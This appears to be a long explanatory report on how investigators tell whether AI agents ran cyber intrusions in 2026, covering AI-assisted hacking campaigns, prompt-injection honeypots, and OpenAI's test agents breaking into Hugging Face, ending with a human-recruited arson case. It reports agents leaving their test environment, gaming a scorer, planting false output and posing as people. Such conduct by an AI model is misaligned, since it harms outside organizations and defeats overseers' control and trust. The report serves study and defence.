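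A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, and Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* adds that some tasks lasted more than five days. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had tricked its server into running their commands.

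Patient human hackers work in much the same way, and companies pay security testers to do so. The scale is harder to explain as human work. A hundred break-ins at 23 hours each would take 2,300 hours, and the campaign had been running for about three weeks, or roughly 500 hours. One person could not have done it by hand, but five people working around the clock could have. Each victim also saw only its own share of the activity. Fagerland knew that agents were responsible because he was watching them, so he did not have to infer it from their persistence.

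Unit 42 recovered the logs of a similar search. An agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek looked for servers with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 exposed servers, but only one looked vulnerable, and the agent's attack on it failed. The agent then surveyed ten families of software and chose a different program, n8n. *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent probed about 40 n8n systems and found three running vulnerable versions. It also tried more than 50 others and broke into none of them.

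A script can work through a list of known flaws, but it would not normally compare ten families of software by how widely people use them and how severe their flaws are. The logs showed that comparison, but the owners of the n8n servers would have seen only some failed requests.

### Invented results

Language models sometimes report things that are not true, so the operators in GTG-1002 had to check everything the model reported. Anthropic says its model often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported credentials that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery.

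An invented password is useful evidence if investigators can see the report in which the model claimed to have found it. On the victim's machine, it appears only as a failed login, which a guess or an old password would also produce. People also make false claims about their hacking. After developers released fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google's analysts attribute a flood of such exploits to language models. But a person who wanted credit could have asked a model for an exploit and posted it untested, so a non-working exploit does not show that an agent published it.

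### Text planted to catch a model

Researchers can also test attackers with a honeypot, a decoy system left open to attack so that they can study whoever attacks it. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran on ten internet addresses. The researchers hid instructions in text that an attacker would see, a technique known as prompt injection. In the login banner, for example, they asked any language model reading it to enter an odd command, "cat8193". In another message, they asked for the same command with the name of the first US president added.

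A person would understand the request but an ordinary script would not, so the researchers also measured how quickly the attacker responded. Their own test agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so speed alone could not identify an agent. An attacker counted as a confirmed agent only if it showed that it understood the request and responded too quickly to be a person.

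In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. One of the attackers who followed the planted instructions often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought this attacker was probably human. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones as of December 2025, the most recent counts available.

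When agents are this rare, even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one attempt in a million comes from an agent, and that a test catches every agent but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other attempts. In ten million attempts, it would flag all ten by agents and about 100 by people or scripts. Although the test's likelihood ratio is 100,000, only about one in eleven flagged attempts would come from an agent.

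The honeypot could also have missed agents, because it watched one kind of service and newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that prompt injection is generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. The low count from 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026, when Fagerland found about two dozen malicious Cairn installations within weeks.

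Pasquini and colleagues tried a different kind of decoy, which offers something an attacker wants but requires information first. One decoy offered passwords and access keys, but only after the attacking software named the model it was running and wrote several short work records. The researchers then compared sequences of two to five characters in those records with sequences in samples from known models. They also tested for the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. For example, some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so the agent later tries to log in with the shortened version. A person copying the password from a screen would normally enter all of it.

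They call the power of a test to tell agents apart δ, and define it as

δ(g) = E_{c≠c′}[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))]

Here g is a step at which the decoy asks for input, and A_c is an agent with a particular model and harness. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if two agents give the same answers with the same probabilities and 1 if they have no possible answers in common. E averages this distance over all pairs of different agents. A page that every agent opens in the same way scores close to 0, and a request for a paragraph of prose scores much higher.

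The researchers identified the correct model among 15 candidates in 90 to 92 per cent of runs on two of the decoys when they combined the declared names with the writing. In a separate test with four harnesses, they identified the right one 92 per cent of the time. However, every attacker in the experiment was an AI agent, and none of the pairs in the formula includes a person, so these rates don't measure how likely it is that an unknown attacker is a model at all.

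Agents were also unreliable when they named themselves. In 32 per cent of runs, an agent gave at least one false name, often that of an older model. Thirteen of the 15 models at some point claimed to be the same retired version of Claude. One agent running on Grok 4.6 gave its true name once and used 69 different names or spellings in 123 attempts to connect. Nobody had instructed these agents to deceive, whereas somebody planted the misleading header in Olympic Destroyer. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names they gave became even less useful, but their writing still helped to identify the model.

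Text planted as a test can show that a model read it and acted on it, but the model may still have been following a person's orders. To find out, Palisade used its honeypot to ask agents that had acted on the planted text for their original instructions. This did not work in the fast session that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail.

### Prompts, logs and keys

Records from the attacking side are much better evidence, because they can show both what the model did and what a person asked it to do. Anthropic could read the GTG-1002 operators' messages. In Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes brief interventions such as "Yes, continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" In one example from Anthropic's report, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent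 two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent refers to tactical work, such as scanning, testing passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets, when to start exploiting a weakness, and which data to take. The AI's share of the work does not show how much of it a person ordered, because an operation could be 99 per cent automated and still do exactly what its operator wanted.

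Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic's report contains no log extracts and no list of the attackers' addresses. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who praised the company's openness but asked how it had noticed the attack, how it knew the attacker was Chinese-backed and which organizations were targets. Anthropic cited the hackers' digital infrastructure and some other clues as evidence of the link with China, according to Mint. Anthropic was in a better position than Clark to know whether an AI had done the work, but Clark published the commands, so readers can find the weak points in his argument and judge the rest of it.

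Investigators without provider logs have mostly relied on the attackers' mistakes. Unit 42 got its logs because the DeepSeek agent started a file server that exposed the operation to the internet. Google's analysts found a framework called exploit_agent on another exposed server. Help Net Security says the framework compares a web application's code before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it with no person involved. The server also held data stolen from victims.

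NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not explicitly establish that exploit_agent stole the data. In the Unit 42 case, an investigator who found only the AI agent and the stolen data on one server could easily have credited the agent with its operator's work. The operator ran the agent and also attacked systems by hand, and Unit 42 found that none of the agent's attacks succeeded. The company confirmed three successful break-ins, all manual. It also reported that the operator ran commands on 11 other machines, again in manual attacks, but The Hacker News points out that Unit 42 did not reconcile the two counts.

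Keys that give access to a model are weaker evidence than logs, since they show only that somebody could use it. Unit 42 found signs of OpenAI's Codex in the operator's folders but could not confirm that he had used it, because the chat logs had not survived. Tracing a key to its owner may also lead to another victim rather than to whoever ran the system, because attackers steal access to AI models and resell it. Help Net Security reports cases in which stolen access ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

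### Why investigators concluded that a person was in charge

In each of these cases, investigators assumed or inferred that a person was behind the AI. Their grounds varied a good deal.

| Case | How investigators knew or inferred that AI did the work | Grounds for a human operator |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's records of its own model | People's messages to the model; infrastructure linked to China |
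| Sysdig intrusion | Commands that appeared to respond to earlier results | A general view that attackers are replacing scripts with AI |
| Unit 42's DeepSeek case | Session logs from an exposed server | A Telegram instruction, two aliases, a GitHub account and manual attacks |
| Cairn | Direct observation of exposed installations | Instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters |
| exploit_agent | The framework on an exposed server | Russian comments in a settings file; an interest in French websites |
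| Artex | Officials' statements about the tool | Targets and timing that fitted Chinese intelligence |

Unit 42 had the best evidence about an individual. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that the company traced the aliases "knaithe" and "KnYuan" to a Chinese-speaking person in the city of Zhuhai who maintained a public project on software flaws. The company also recovered the instruction that started the agent. In the Cairn case, Fagerland could read the hacker's requests, including preferred methods of attack. These instructions are good evidence that a person ordered the break-ins, even though the agents chose most of the steps.

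The language of a comment is less reliable evidence. Models write in many languages and often follow the language of their instructions or of the material they are working with. The Chinese note in the Sysdig session could reflect a Chinese-speaking operator or just the tendencies of a particular model. The Russian comments on the exploit_agent server seem somewhat stronger evidence, since one labelled the model keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", which sounds like a person organizing a project. But a coding agent could also have written that label, since such agents write settings files, and in the VoidLink case an AI model had written plans for three teams that did not exist.

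The evidence in the Artex case is the least direct. Artex is an open-source tool that automates attacks. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026, originally for defence. In December, US officials told *The New York Times* that hackers linked to China had probably used it in breaches of government systems. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* gives some of the reasoning, which is that Chinese intelligence has spent years trying to enter such networks, and several successful breaches at about the same time looked unusual. China denied involvement.

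Anyone could have used Artex, however. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed Artex control panels by early November, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. An FBI alert that month did not connect Artex with the government breaches or attribute them to China. Microsoft had found a China-aligned group using Artex against hundreds of organizations, but this does not show that the same group attacked the US agencies. Officials may have classified evidence that establishes who did, but the public case depends mostly on who would have wanted to break in.

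### A familiar place for an unfamiliar actor

By late 2026, the "hacker with an AI agent" had become a familiar type. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes the second such campaign that the security company Hunt.io had found in a few months. Tenable grouped the incidents it reviewed into a single "agentic AI threat cluster". Clark, in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, used the term "agentic threat actor" for an intrusion later in May. That label describes how an attack works, and an analyst could apply it whether or not a person had given the orders.

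An AI system acting without a human operator could have sent the same commands as in the intrusion that Sysdig recorded, through the same addresses and with the same comment in Chinese. If the traces are equally probable with and without a human operator, they give investigators no reason to change what they already believed. They have good reason to expect a person. In GTG-1002, the DeepSeek case and the Cairn case, investigators could see the instructions, and a person had given them. An analyst who always assumed a human operator would probably be right most of the time.

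The assumption can also be hard to correct, because each intrusion that analysts attribute to a hacker using an agent makes the next such attribution look safer. If one of those intrusions had no human behind it, the evidence on the victim's side might not reveal the mistake. AI systems can carry out intrusions that no one ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

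Finding a human instruction would not always settle the question either, because almost every agent starts with some task from a person. Investigators have to compare that task with what the agent did. When Unit 42's agent switched from Langflow to n8n, it apparently chose the new target without being told to, but it was still carrying out its operator's task. If a person had instead asked it to test their own company's servers and it had then attacked servers belonging to others, the log would also begin with a human instruction. An investigator who recovered only the later part of either log would see an agent choosing its own targets and would find no instruction from a person.

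### When people pass for autonomous AI

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and credit an AI with something a person wrote or requested. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Readers took many posts as examples of agents acting on their own, but people reportedly wrote or steered some of them. An agent's account and model-like prose don't show who had the idea for a post, because a person can tell an agent what to write or imitate its style.

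A dispute in February 2026 was harder to resolve. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, rejected an agent's code, the agent published a post attacking him. People disagreed about how responsible the agent's operator was. The agent might have written and published the post without being asked, or the operator might have requested it, and the text would look much the same in both cases.

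Operators are often the only people with the prompts and logs that could show whether an AI ran the operation, and they may have reasons to mislead. Someone who ordered a personal attack might prefer to blame the agent, while someone on Moltbook might want an invented post to pass as the spontaneous work of an AI. A person might also give an agent a combative personality and leave it running without ever asking for an attack. That person would bear some responsibility for any attack that followed, but investigators could read every instruction and find no order to carry it out.

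## Who noticed when AI agents acted without orders in 2026?

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have read many of the agents' logs. We can therefore compare what Hugging Face worked out at the time with what the agents were doing, which is rarely possible for a network intrusion.

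### What Hugging Face worked out by itself

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes an intrusion at the company to an autonomous AI agent system that ran it from beginning to end. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real signals from routine security alerts, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. Staff then used their own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events.

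Hugging Face began with commercial models, which would not process real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours. Hugging Face says this work would usually take days.

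Hugging Face correctly concluded that an AI system had run the intrusion, but it did not know whose system it was and reported the matter to law enforcement. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one that had none. The agents came from an experiment by OpenAI, a kind of source Hugging Face had not considered. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual safety filters switched off for a test.

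Hugging Face recognized that an AI system had carried out the attack but treated it as a hacker's tool. The company did not discuss whether a person had ordered the attack, though its wording implied that someone had. It wrote of an attacker "bound by no usage policy" and warned that AI tools make long campaigns cheaper to run. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also described the incident as a glimpse of defenders using AI against their adversaries' AI tools. This reading was sensible in July, since investigators who could see the instructions behind earlier AI-run intrusions had found a person giving them.

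### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI was better placed to recognize its own agents, and it had several chances. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory. In May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving one another notes on that server. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the server this way and noticed some forbidden internet access.

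On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and took it down, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet.

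The responders in June correctly identified agents in a test as the source of the scanning but mistakenly treated it as a nuisance. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company was unaware of the attack as it happened.

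OpenAI also missed the connection after Hugging Face had described the attack in public. Hugging Face had just announced that a swarm of agents, apparently built on software for security research, had attacked it over a weekend when OpenAI wrote to it as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI had traced unauthorized scanning to a hacking test three weeks earlier, but nobody there seems to have connected this with the attack on Hugging Face.

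### How the two investigations met

OpenAI discovered that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion after an alert about separate activity. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to the package server. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some of them ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says this activity played no part in that intrusion and that nothing suggested a link at the time. The alert might never have come if the agents had stopped for good on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended.

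While investigating, responders found that agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service, which the report calls Organization 1. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

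These three matches differ in strength. Passwords and access keys can leak to more than one intruder, and OpenAI says only that the credentials made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident. The Organization 1 account has a similar weakness, because the agents got into it with a login that someone had left exposed on the internet. The hostname of an internal server is stronger evidence. But Hugging Face could have taken it to mean that the intruder had also attacked OpenAI, which was partly true, since the agents had taken over OpenAI's server on their way out. OpenAI settled the matter by finding its agents' actions in its own records.

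OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The two companies' accounts still differed slightly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report includes all three.

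At first, it also appeared to reporters that the agents had broken into Modal, a company that rents out computing power. According to Forlini, Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's own systems were intact. One of Modal's customers had left a program open to the internet, and the agents had used it as a base for the main attack.

### What gave the agents away

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, describes how the company reconstructed the intrusion. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, which they sorted into about 6,280 groups. The actions took place between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days.

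A small team working in shifts could keep up that average, but the pattern of the work suggested an AI more strongly. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian reproduces a longer extract from the timeline. It describes an intruder that repeatedly lost its working environment, rebuilt its tools each time and returned to leads it had dropped earlier. Most of its actions failed, and few people would have the patience to work like that through thousands of actions.

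The volume also made the route harder for the defenders to trace. The few actions that worked were buried among thousands that did not, and Hugging Face had to connect many faint signals from separate systems to see the route. It considers reconstruction by hand impractical at this scale. A monitor without its own AI tools might have collected the same evidence but never finished analyzing it.

As in the VoidLink case, the best evidence came from files on a machine that the other side had failed to secure. While Hugging Face's staff were stopping the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from a machine outside the company's network that the agents were using as a base. The logs let the staff match what they had seen on their own servers to individual commands and to "evaluation submissions", which are answers handed in for a test. This suggests that the agents were probably taking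 a test.

They also looked at what the agents took. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. Hugging Face held plenty that a thief could have sold or used for extortion, so the choice of datasets made an ordinary criminal much less likely and suggested an actor interested in ExploitGym. A human security researcher might have wanted the same files, however. The company had already recognized an AI system by 16 July, apparently without relying on the choice of datasets.

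Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, also noticed that every time the agent sent a cloud service a command that could have destroyed something, it set an option that only simulates the result. He told Forlini that it "wasn't trying to break things". This is evidence against sabotage, but it does little to show whether the intruder was an AI, because a careful human might also avoid destroying things so as not to attract attention.

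### Why did the agents do it?

Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the solutions to their test, and presented this as an inference. The evidence for it was good, because the agents were taking a hacking test and had gone straight to the datasets that seemed to hold the answers.

Researchers with access to OpenAI's records reached a different conclusion. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judge that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring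 program worked.

Their explanation starts with faulty tasks in ExploitGym, where an agent passes by capturing a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to use did not give it access. Agents stuck on these tasks found one another on the message board and began looking for ways to cheat. Within about four hours they had worked out how the test generates its flags, which let them produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything.

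The agents were reluctant to submit those answers because they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would review their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led hundreds of them to break into Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up a transcript check.

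It is hard to see how anyone could have inferred the agents' motive from Hugging Face's servers. An agent looking for stolen answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would search for the same names and open the same files, so the activity would be about equally likely under either motive. The agents already had the answers, which points to the second motive, but the evidence for this was on a message board inside OpenAI.

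The two conclusions are closer than they seem. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the same title, reports that the most common reason the agents gave for joining in was to learn about the scorer. Other stated reasons were to get the solution to a particular task, or to get credentials and infrastructure that other agents could share. Hugging Face was right about some of the agents, but it had described the intruder as a single agent with a single purpose.

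METR and Redwood's account also has weaknesses. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could remove material from the published report, although the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had to rely on the written reasoning of the agents they were studying, which is much better evidence of motive than a server log but may leave things out.

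An outside team with less access was more cautious about motive. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes files that the agents had stored in two public areas of Hugging Face's site. One of the agents' tools searched for the names of the tests, which fits both accounts. But much of the toolkit went well beyond what was needed to find test answers, and the team could not work out why the agents had altered one software image. It concluded that nothing in the files distinguished these agents from an intruder with much broader aims.

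### Who was the actor?

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. This conflicts with the assumption that an activity cluster has one operator.

One agent came fairly close to being a ringleader. It named itself PHASEONE, followed by a suffix that OpenAI has withheld, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE. But its main projects were attempts to fool the scorer, and a different agent found the credentials and later designed the upload that made it possible to get into Hugging Face. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were copying the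 method.

No single agent planned the whole intrusion. Treating the 700 agents as one actor would have been good enough to identify their owner, because they all belonged to OpenAI, but it would have misled an investigator about what the intruder wanted or might do next.

Hugging Face correctly reported in its timeline that no human directed the individual steps, but that does not settle whether a person had ordered the attack. OpenAI had asked agents to exploit particular programs in a closed environment. The transcripts show agents acknowledging that Hugging Face was outside their task and joining in anyway.

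An investigator who found the instruction without the rest of the records could easily have mistaken it for a hacker's orders. It came from people who had deliberately removed the AI model's safety filters, and it told the model to break into software.

Who was behind an intrusion also affects how others respond to it. Schneier thinks this one would have caused an international crisis if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. He also asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compares the intrusion with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of the laboratory. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

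### Evidence that anyone could have found

The agents left a good deal of evidence in publicly accessible places. Monitoring software run by the team that wrote in SC Media found the two storage areas during the attack. The agents had uploaded material there over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, and the software catalogued 544 items and retrieved 510 of them. The items included an AI agent's private strategy notes, session transcript and error log from an earlier security test. Anyone who opened those files that weekend would have had good reason to suspect that AI agents were responsible and were taking a test. But the software had collected the files automatically, and the team published its interpretation of them only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had explained the incident.

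Another trail went unnoticed for more than two months. On 11 September, the people behind Parse, a small company, learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched public records of scanned web addresses and found a chain of shortened links. Each link held a fragment of computer code and the address of the next link. Together, the fragments formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain mentioned OpenAI's package server.

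*Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by Swarm traces, presents what they and several other researchers found over the next two weeks. The agents had created almost a million such links, which the researchers used to rebuild more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and said it already had copies, but it did not know about this list of links until the researchers reported it on 21 September.

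It is encouraging for outside monitors that people with no access to either company's logs found evidence connecting the victim with the owner of the agents. But they began searching after they were told that OpenAI's agents were involved, when the whole story had been public for weeks. In July, the same links would have been a few among millions of shortened addresses, and nobody had a reason to read them.

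### Visits to public websites

The Hugging Face agents behaved like serious intruders and soon set off alarms. Other agents that year acted in ways a website's owner might hardly notice. In late September, using only public data, staff at the company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating reports that OpenAI agents had been probing the websites of the Australian government and other organizations since March.

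*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026) suggests that somebody had asked the agents to look up health and economic statistics, possibly as part of a test. When the agents could not get a figure in the permitted way, they tried other ways. They looked for exposed configuration files on a climate website, sent a US Department of Education database the kind of request hackers use to extract extra records, and read data from an unfinished version of an Australian health statistics site. As far as the investigators know, everything the agents obtained was already public. The investigators found no evidence that the attempts on the climate site had succeeded, and did not confirm that the database request had worked.

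An administrator who noticed one of these requests would probably have taken it for routine probing by a hacker or an automated scanner, since public websites get a lot of it. The requests were odd because they used hacking methods to seek prescription figures that anyone can download. The Hugging Face agents showed a similar mismatch when they took control of a company's servers and used them to look for material about a test. Effort out of proportion to the value of the target may be a useful clue that an AI system is pursuing a narrow task. This clue would not help identify an AI system seeking money, computing power or other things that people also want.

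At least one person did react. On 21 June, an account called ResearchHelperY posted on a public wiki, asking for exact prescription data and ways to retrieve it. An administrator later deleted the page, but may have done so simply because the post was unwanted. It is not known who or what the administrator thought had written it. It is also not known what the operators of a Medicare portal thought was behind agents' activity there.

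### Anthropic's tests and other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Two of the three were reportedly unaware of the intrusion. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Automated defences removed it.

Those defences worked well without any attribution. A program that screens software packages only has to determine whether a package is harmful, not who wrote it or why. Removing the package may even end the inquiry, because the danger has passed and few people will spend days tracing the author of one more malicious upload.

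In another case, agents run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, posed as people when dealing with a software maintainer. It is not known whether the maintainer believed them. Someone in that position has less evidence than Hugging Face did, because they see only a few plausible messages, without a record of thousands of actions or logs from the other side. Volunteer maintainers also deal with strangers all the time and rarely have a reason to ask who they are.

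The table lists the cases with the clearest sequence of events. The times run from the first known activity or alert, except in the first row.

| Case | Who noticed | What they took it for | How the truth emerged | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face's monitoring software and staff | An AI agent system belonging to an unknown attacker | OpenAI reported credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | Four days after Hugging Face's announcement |
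| Scanning inside OpenAI in June | OpenAI's monitoring tool and responders | A test that did not need to be stopped | A separate alert in July led OpenAI to Hugging Face | About three weeks |
| Attempts to use Parse in June | Not known | Not known | The people behind Parse learned in September whose agents they were | About three months |
| Probing of government and research websites | Outside researchers, from public records | Website owners' view not known | Researchers reconstructed the agents' requests | Up to six months |
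| Three organizations in Anthropic's tests | Automated defences, for the malicious package; two organizations were reportedly unaware | Not known | Anthropic disclosed the breaches | Up to about three months |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have recognized an AI system without outside help. It was unusually well equipped because its staff worked with AI models every day, used an AI system to sort their security alerts, and could run a large model on their own machines. A hospital or a small shop might not have noticed the same intruder, and if it had, it would probably have called in an outside firm.

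In the other cases, the explanation came from the developer or from researchers who already knew which company's agents to look for. Google and Meta also had incidents in tests during the year. Agents are easiest to identify in tests, because the company knows they are active, has their logs and can be fairly sure what it asked them to do. OpenAI had all of these advantages in June and July and still took more than three weeks to identify its agents.

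### The incidents that nobody found

Most of these agents also made little effort to hide from their victims. The agents in the Hugging Face case did tamper with records, and Swarm traces describes attempts to delete traces of their work. In at least 96 of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, more than 7 per cent, an agent had planted false output. But this tampering was aimed at the scorer, and all the examples the researchers saw were small and easy to notice. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. One of the worst cases he and his colleagues found was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The agents that posed as people to the software maintainer are a partial exception, because they deceived the maintainer from the start.

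A system that did try to stay hidden from the people around it would presumably be harder to recognize, but the incidents of 2026 don't show how much harder. They also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the list includes only incidents that a developer found in its own logs, that a capable victim investigated, or that left public traces someone came across. It omits any break-in that the victim never noticed and the developer never looked for, as well as any that the victim blamed on a human hacker and stopped investigating.

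Records of even a known incident can be incomplete. Majid and colleagues found that some of the services the agents passed through kept no lasting record, or kept one that outsiders could not read. They could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data, and neither can anyone else who has only the public evidence.

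## What can hired intermediaries reveal about who employs them?

The agents in the 2026 incidents mostly acted on other computers, so they left logs. An AI system that hires people leaves much less evidence of that kind. In the warehouse example, a person signs the lease and people stand at the door. An investigator looking for signs of a model, such as commands that respond to what a server has just returned, will find ordinary human work. The employer still leaves traces in the messages that carried its instructions, in the payments, and in which tasks it wanted done, where and in what order.

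### What each person in the chain knows

Suppose the employer deals only with a recruiter, who hires a local manager, who hires the guards. A guard knows his manager, his hours and his pay, and can perhaps tell investigators what is in the building. The manager handles the rent and the deliveries, so he knows the site best, but he may have seen the employer's instructions only in the recruiter's words. The recruiter can supply the original messages, an account name and where the money came from. He can also say who he thinks was writing to him, though he may be wrong.

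Investigators who trace the hiring chain past the recruiter may find another person to question if the employer is human, but they will find only an account if it is an AI, and nobody in the chain can get them the records behind that account.

Hiring more people makes it likelier that someone will talk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of 20 people has a 5 per cent chance of talking to an investigator, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them talks is

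1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

But the chance that the recruiter talks is still 5 per cent, and he is the one with the original messages. Police can raise that chance by using one person's account to find and arrest the next. An outside monitor cannot arrest anyone, so it depends much more on which person happens to talk.

### A warehouse fire in London

European authorities have attributed several recent arson and sabotage attacks to Russian services that recruit local people through the messaging app Telegram. One London prosecution left a detailed public record. On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton that held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. The Crown Prosecution Service says the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, recruited the two organizers, Dylan Earl and Jake Reeves. In the sentencing remarks for *Rex v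 Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the judge put the overall damage at about £1.3 million and described who recruited whom.

| Person | Part in the fire | What he knew at the time | Whom he could identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Asmena | Rose lit the fire and Asmena waited in the car | Not why anyone wanted the warehouse burned | Mensah |
| Mensah | Planned the trip, recruited Rose and Asmena, filmed the fire | Not the reason, only that there was money in it | Reeves, a friend from college, and Earl |
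| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Someone online had told him the target was a "bad person" | Earl |
| Earl | Took the job from contacts on Telegram | His contacts supported Russia's war, and the warehouse had links to Ukraine | Two accounts, "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike" |

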